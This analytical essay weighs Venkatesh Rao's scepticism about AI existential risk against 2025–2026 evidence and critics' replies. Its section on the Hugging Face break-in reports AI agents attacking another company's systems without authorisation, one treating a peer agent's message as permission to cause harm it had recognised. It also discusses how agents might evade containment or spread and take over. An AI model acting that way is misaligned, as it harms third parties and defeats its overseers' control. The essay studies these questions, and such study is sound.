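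A study of planetary motion gives stronger evidence against the idea that good prediction brings understanding. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million simulated sequences of orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas that best described the model's answers were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next, and one of them didn't include distance.

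Vafa and colleagues also gave three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a small version of the task, without telling them that the numbers were forces, and most of the results were poor. But their main experiment used no text, only clean, orderly data about objects moving in space, which is much closer than the internet to what Rao calls worldlike. The model still missed the law, so the failure can't be blamed on text. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traced the failure to the model's design and found that such models do learn Newton's version once their designers build in a few general assumptions, such as that nearby positions are similar and that the recent past matters most.

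*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says it is still contested whether language models have world models, and notes that the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks models that work by predicting the next word lack them in principle. The evidence shows that models trained on text learn real structure in space and time, contrary to what Rao wrote in 2022, but a model can predict well without having found the rule behind what it predicts.

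### Acting without a body

The other question is whether a system needs a body to act effectively. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of these tasks involve software. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

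The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent's work on paid freelance projects is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The model still fell short on most projects, and the index doesn't cover physical work such as plumbing or nursing. But a system without a body now does a good deal of work that people pay professionals to do, so at least this kind of effective agency doesn't require a body.

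*A Camera, Not an Engine II* (Rao, 2026) offers a partial answer. It argues that AI agents have so far worked mainly in highly "playable" domains such as chess, where no new pieces appear mid-game and surprises come from a player's mistakes rather than missing information. Rao says agents in messier settings need much richer feedback, or they will do damage they don't notice. Software fits his description of a playable domain well, because an agent can run its code and see whether it works. Freelance work for a client fits it less well, but the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% took 13 months.

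Rao could also say that these agents no longer learn only from text. Developers now train them by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and is rewarded for success, and much of this happens in software environments. An agent that edits a file, runs a program and reads the error message is interacting with an environment that responds to its actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that training on records of such interaction can help a language model predict the results of its actions. Ma and Narayanan likewise argue that a consistent digital environment can give an agent's symbols meaning, though they expect AI to achieve this first with a body, because rich simulated worlds are hard to build. Rao has already accepted self-play at Go as faintly worldlike training.

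This is the best reply open to him, but it weakens his argument whether or not training in software environments is worldlike. If it is, the leading agents of 2026, like AlphaGo Zero, might have SIILTBness, and the third premise no longer rules out special fears about them. If it isn't, a system can become a capable agent without worldlike experience, and the premise gives no reason to expect such systems to remain harmless. The argument worked fairly well against fears of GPT-3, but in both cases it is much less effective against fears of later models.

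None of this settles whether any model has experiences. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues recommend checking AI systems for features that scientific theories of consciousness treat as important. The results can make consciousness in a given system seem more or less likely, but they can't yet settle the question because the theories disagree. Beckmann and colleagues could test for a map by changing the taxi's position inside the model and watching where it turned, but nobody has a comparable test for experience.

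## Whether alignment is more than ordinary engineering safety

Since nobody can yet test a machine for experience, a lot depends on Rao's fourth premise, that an AI with experience would still pose only ordinary engineering risks. Rao doesn't fully commit to this premise in the 2022 essay, whose last pages leave room for a coherent alignment problem, however unlikely. He went further in replies to readers soon afterwards, writing that any AI with full SIILTBness would "automatically" have properties that bring the alignment problem within normal risk management. He thought living with such an AI would be closer to "aligning" with sharks or with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19.

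Rao argues in the essay that the dangerous machine will almost certainly never exist, whereas in the reply he says that it could exist and we could handle it. He may believe both, but he never says which properties would make the machine manageable, and his examples don't help much. People mostly avoid sharks rather than align them. SARS-CoV-2 killed millions of people even though epidemiology was already a mature profession. If that counts as an ordinary risk, then calling a danger "ordinary" helps us decide who should work on it, but is very little help in deciding how worried to be.

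### Byrnes's question and Rao's answer

Rao was answering a question from Steven Byrnes, which another reader copied over from LessWrong because only paying subscribers could comment on the newsletter. Byrnes supposed, for the sake of argument, that Rao was right and that a powerful agent needs training in a robot body. He then asked which of these Rao believed, and said why he himself rejected all of them:

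- **Nobody will ever build such an AI.** Byrnes replied that "never" is a very long time. If bodies are the only route to a powerful agent, people will take that route sooner or later.
- **It would not want to crush humanity.** Byrnes replied that nobody has solved the alignment problem, so nobody can promise this.
- **It would not be able to.** Here Byrnes brought in his fast, self-copying von Neumanns.

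He also thought a body need not slow such an AI down for long, because it could copy its mind into a virtual body in a simulated world and would then need only computing power.

Rao partly conceded the first point. He called even his own route to such an AI "rife with massively unlikely developments", but accepted that forever is a long time. Most of his reply concerns what the AI could do, and he offered no separate argument about what it would want.

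Rao thinks the hard part of acting in the world is coping with worldlike experience, which takes more than computing power. In his view, people who fear AI assume that more computation can raise every kind of agency, until the machine is as far beyond us as we are beyond viruses. He believes that a machine with 100 times as much computation as a human would not be 100 times better at getting things done, because the returns level off and humans are already close to that point. This may be partly why evolution hasn't produced anything smarter. "Computation is a powerful force, but reality is more powerful," he writes. He considers "instant self-replication" a scare phrase that makes people imagine supercomputers spreading through the universe like bacteria in a petri dish, and he wants more than "hand-waving" before he believes in it.

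Rao is surely partly right, since many plans have to wait for experiments, deliveries and other people's decisions, and faster thinking doesn't remove the wait. But he makes two claims, that returns to intelligence level off and that humans are already near the top, and only the second is reassuring. His only evidence for the second is evolution. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on a few meals a day, and natural selection favors surviving offspring, not skill at running a company or a war. Cities are only several thousand years old, so evolution has had little time to respond to any advantage that intelligence brings in them. Our brains could therefore have stopped growing far below any point at which more intelligence would stop helping much.

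Byrnes's scenario relies on speed and numbers, so a limit on how capable one mind can be doesn't weaken it. Rao's doubts about self-replication do apply, because a billion copies would need many chips and a lot of electricity. That is a good reason to doubt that the copying would be "instant", but a weaker reason to doubt that a program could spread to existing computers.

### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

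The idea of a human ceiling is also hard to reconcile with Rao's own "superhistory", in which machines accumulate decades or centuries of experience per week. If competence comes from experience, and machines can gather so much more of it, it is not clear why their competence should stop near ours. Rao could answer that experience accumulates this quickly only where a computer can simulate the world or learn from a good record of it, as in chess and Go but not in politics.

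Mathematics allows it too, and in 2026 AI went well past what people had managed there. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

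Mowshowitz also reported that more proofs quickly followed, some of them from Google. Machines have an advantage in this kind of work because a developer can run many at once. Ten thousand agents working on one problem for a week would together do nearly two centuries of work.

So humans were not near the ceiling in mathematics. But Rao's saturation claim was about agency in the world, so this doesn't disprove it. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Generals and finance ministers get no such feedback. Many mathematicians would be mediocre politicians, and an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might be one too.

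But a machine could do great harm in the open world using mainly skills that it had practised in closed ones. For example, it is easy to check whether a program can break into a computer, and hospitals, banks and power grids run on computers. Rao seems to have changed his view on this. His post of September 5, 2026, *The Curiously Playable Universe*, is subtitled "More of the universe appears to be more playable than we expected", and "playable" is his word for the domains that suit AI agents.

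The strongest view related to Rao's puts more emphasis on AI's effects being delayed than on a limit to what AI can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They warn that a high benchmark score is a poor guide to how useful a system will be in real work, and they are sceptical about superintelligence.

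This argument keeps the sound part of Rao's reply, that reality slows things down, without relying on a premise about experience or a guess about evolution. Narayanan and Kapoor also draw a more practical conclusion, that policy should aim mainly at resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand shocks. But their argument is strongest for AI that organisations decide to adopt. A hospital may take ten years to approve a diagnostic system, but that approval process wouldn't slow down an AI agent that breaks into the hospital's network.

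### Copies, second chances and financial markets

One of Rao's readers argued to him that you or I can't take over the US government because we would have to recruit other people and somebody would get us arrested, not because we aren't smart enough. An AI could recruit copies of itself instead. The reader thought that even a copied human mind with a company's cloud-computing account could disable most of the world's computers, and offered this as a lower bound on what a misaligned superintelligence might do.

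Rao replied that everything specific in this scenario was "well within the scope of the history of normal engineering risk management". He saw managing it as a natural extension of learning to deal with reactor meltdowns and chemical leaks.

The reader answered that people survive a meltdown and then investigate it, change the design, or close the region's nuclear plants. After a near-total loss of computing, they could not simply investigate and make changes. One careful company would not be enough to prevent this, since the danger comes from whoever has enough chips and the least caution.

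A longer reply on LessWrong made the same point about learning from failure. Car makers recall cars and software companies issue updates, so most engineering gets safer through its mistakes. The reply's author thought AI might well fail in big but survivable ways first, but that developers might also deploy a misaligned system so widely that its first serious failure caused irreversible damage. The author conceded that the same may be true of nuclear weapons. This gives Rao only limited support, because although Rao counts nuclear war as an ordinary risk, nobody proposes to make it safer by trial and error. People already face some dangers that they must handle correctly the first time, and they rely on treaties, secrecy and a fair amount of luck to do so.

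In the same reply, the author argued that the ordinary risks on Rao's list differ widely. A bridge usually collapses without bringing down others, and a thermostat is a simple feedback device that engineers understand well. Trading algorithms, which Rao had mentioned in passing, were the example closest to advanced AI. Even a trading firm's senior managers often can't see how its decisions are made. Contracts and collateral tie firms together, so a failure in one place causes trouble somewhere unexpected, sometimes much later. Staff have strong reasons to work around the rules and maximise whatever number sets their bonus, while the costs of a crash fall on everyone else, as they did in 2008. The author expected advanced AIs to be similarly widespread, networked and opaque, and perhaps enough alike to trust and coordinate with one another.

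I̶t is a good comparison, but it supports Rao as well as his critic.

 

Financial regulators have worked on opaque, interconnected systems for generations, using capital requirements, stress tests and rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. These measures don't depend on a theory of machine minds, though they also failed badly in 2008. The comparison shows that AI may be much harder to manage than a bridge, but not that it needs an entirely new discipline. To argue that it does, the critic has to rely on another difference, that bridges and thermostats don't involve software that tries to deceive its users.

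Rao didn't answer these points individually. He called debate between the two sides "largely futile" and compared it to an argument between creationists and evolutionists. He said the essay marked the limits of what interested him and that history could judge. The reader pointed out that if the worried side is right, nobody will be around to learn history's judgment. A writer may choose his subjects by interest, but Rao's choice leaves the fourth premise undefended.

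### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody at OpenAI had authorised it.

The security engineer Heidy Khlaaf read this as a security failure. OpenAI had run unusually persistent agents with reduced safeguards, and had isolated and monitored them poorly. Khlaaf argued that one can judge an attacker's ability only against the defences it faced, and that words like "rogue" blur the difference between an autonomous machine and a badly specified objective in a badly secured environment. This reading supports Rao's fourth premise, since the remedies are familiar, such as better isolation, fewer privileges and closer monitoring.

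Mowshowitz read the same events as an alignment failure, very much like what people worried about AI had predicted. The best evidence for this reading is OpenAI's description of an agent that recognised an attack on Hugging Face would be unauthorised harm, but went ahead after taking another agent's message as permission. Stronger containment might have stopped the agent, but would not explain why its decision changed.

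The readings are closer than they look. A "badly specified objective" is more or less what alignment researchers mean by the problem, and Rao has always accepted alignment in the plain sense of getting a machine to do what its operator intends. The remaining dispute is whether good containment is enough when the contained system is trying to escape. Prisons and banks deal with clever adversaries every day, but the adversary is not usually the product itself.

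In August 2026, Rao published an AI-assisted essay about the break-in that is much more careful than his 2022 essay. It calls anthropomorphism an "insufficient" criticism. Describing the agents' shared records as an inheritance, for example, may fit quite well, because later agents did use what earlier ones had left. The comparison becomes a problem when it brings in things nobody observed, such as loyalty, ambition or a sense of passing time. The essay calls this the Mitty effect, after James Thurber's daydreamer Walter Mitty, who drives past a hospital and imagines he is a great surgeon.

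The agents also convinced themselves, wrongly, that a hidden check would examine how they had reached their answers, and many of them organised their work around it. Rao's essay compares this to an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot runs a power station perfectly while believing that its energy converter is a god. Good results don't prove that the beliefs behind them are true. The essay applies this to people as well, arguing that strict containment may be excellent policy even if the alignment researchers who recommend it have the wrong theory, and that if ordinary security measures prevent a repeat, that won't prove that nothing new happened.

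The essay then separates kinds of autonomy that both sides tend to run together:

| Kind of autonomy | What it means | The essay's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Inventing an independent final aim | Not demonstrated |
| Planning | Working out how to reach an aim | Clearly occurred |
| Organisational | Dividing up work and setting shared rules | Occurred to a nontrivial degree |

This table is useful to Rao's critics. In 2022 he held that words such as "intentionality" refer to nothing in a machine without experience. Here "planning" refers to something in language-model agents, and using the word this way doesn't require first settling whether they feel anything. The standard doom argument also doesn't need a machine to invent a final aim out of nowhere. In Cotra's and Ngo's accounts, for instance, training instils an aim that the developers didn't intend, and the machine becomes dangerous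 by planning how to achieve it.

The essay is right to stress a weakness in the evidence. The agents left so many records that METR, which investigated the incident, had to delegate much of the reading to other AI agents. METR warned that these often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, which may have made the group look more impressive or better coordinated than it was. Instead of more interpretation, the essay proposes fixing the security mistakes, giving many agents a safe shared space and hard separate tasks, and seeing whether they organise themselves again. If they do, poor security explains how the agents escaped but not why they organised.

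### Rao's position in autumn 2026

Rao wrote about AI risk repeatedly that autumn in his newsletter, which was by then AI-assisted. *Our Eukaryotic Moment* (Rao, 2026) repeats his old complaint about vocabulary. It calls "super" and "general" vague and ill-posed, and compares them to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers once added to keep the Earth at the centre of the heavens. It also traces the popular picture of AI to mid-century science fiction, where HAL 9000 and Skynet are both "artificial brains in boxy vats".

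In *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026), Rao writes about the people he was arguing with as part of what he calls the "EA formation", a loose network that grew out of effective altruism and the rationalist community and now reaches into AI safety, AI governance and parts of the AI industry. He used to find the network ignorable, but says "now I take them seriously" because it has become so powerful. He doesn't think its aims are generally bad, but he objects that its members are practised at doubt within a model, where they can move from 80% confidence to 60%, and poor at doubting the model itself.

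The charge of overconfidence is milder than Rao's 2022 charge of nonsense. An overconfident theory, unlike nonsense, can be partly right, and evidence can show which parts are. The charge also applies to Rao. His claim that humans are near the ceiling of agency was a conjecture about the whole future of intelligence, and he offered no measurement for it.

*Cognitive Mercantilism* (Rao, 2026) offers a new explanation for the fear of AI. Before capitalism, Rao writes, European elites thought of wealth as a fixed stock of land and bullion, and assumed that most people were good for little besides farm work. He thinks people who panic about AI treat intelligence the same way, as a scarce treasure that elites must guard from the masses. But when farming came to need far fewer people, the rest did other things and ate better. Rao argues that most people could likewise become large consumers of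 intelligence without producing much of it.

This is a decent answer to someone who fears for their job or for the status of clever people, though it barely addresses how the gains would be shared. It doesn't answer Byrnes, because he was worried about a kind of intelligence that, unlike grain, makes plans.

More surprisingly, Rao has come out in favor of slowing AI development. "Pacing the frontier" means choosing how fast that development proceeds, as the policy writer Anton Leicht explains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). Developers would go faster when security and institutions can cope and slower when they can't, whereas a pause would stop work altogether. Leicht adds that nobody has yet settled how to do it. The subtitle of Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", recommends a slower pace as a way to get further.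 People can support that without any special fear of AI, just as they can support speed limits without any special fear of cars. Still, Rao and some of the people he once compared to ghost-hunters could now support the same policy.

*Our Eukaryotic Moment* departs furthest from Rao's earlier work. About two billion years ago, a simple cell took in a bacterium that became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy to complex cells. Rao suggests that something similar is happening to human culture, with AI as the nucleus and people as the mitochondria. In 2021 he had described AI as a prosthesis that people attach to their own minds, but now he treats people as the component. He also describes the internet differently. In 2022 he called it a "junk heap", and now he sees it as the environment in which AI developed, full of human arguments, jokes and manuals. In his account, AI remains entangled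 with human society and dependent on it.

That dependence is a better reason for calm than the saturation claim, because a system that needs people has a reason to keep them. Rao doesn't present it as reassurance, and says the prospect is neither obviously good nor obviously bad. The biology supports his caution. Complex cells generally keep their mitochondria, but over time most mitochondrial genes moved to the nucleus or disappeared, and mitochondria can no longer live on their own.
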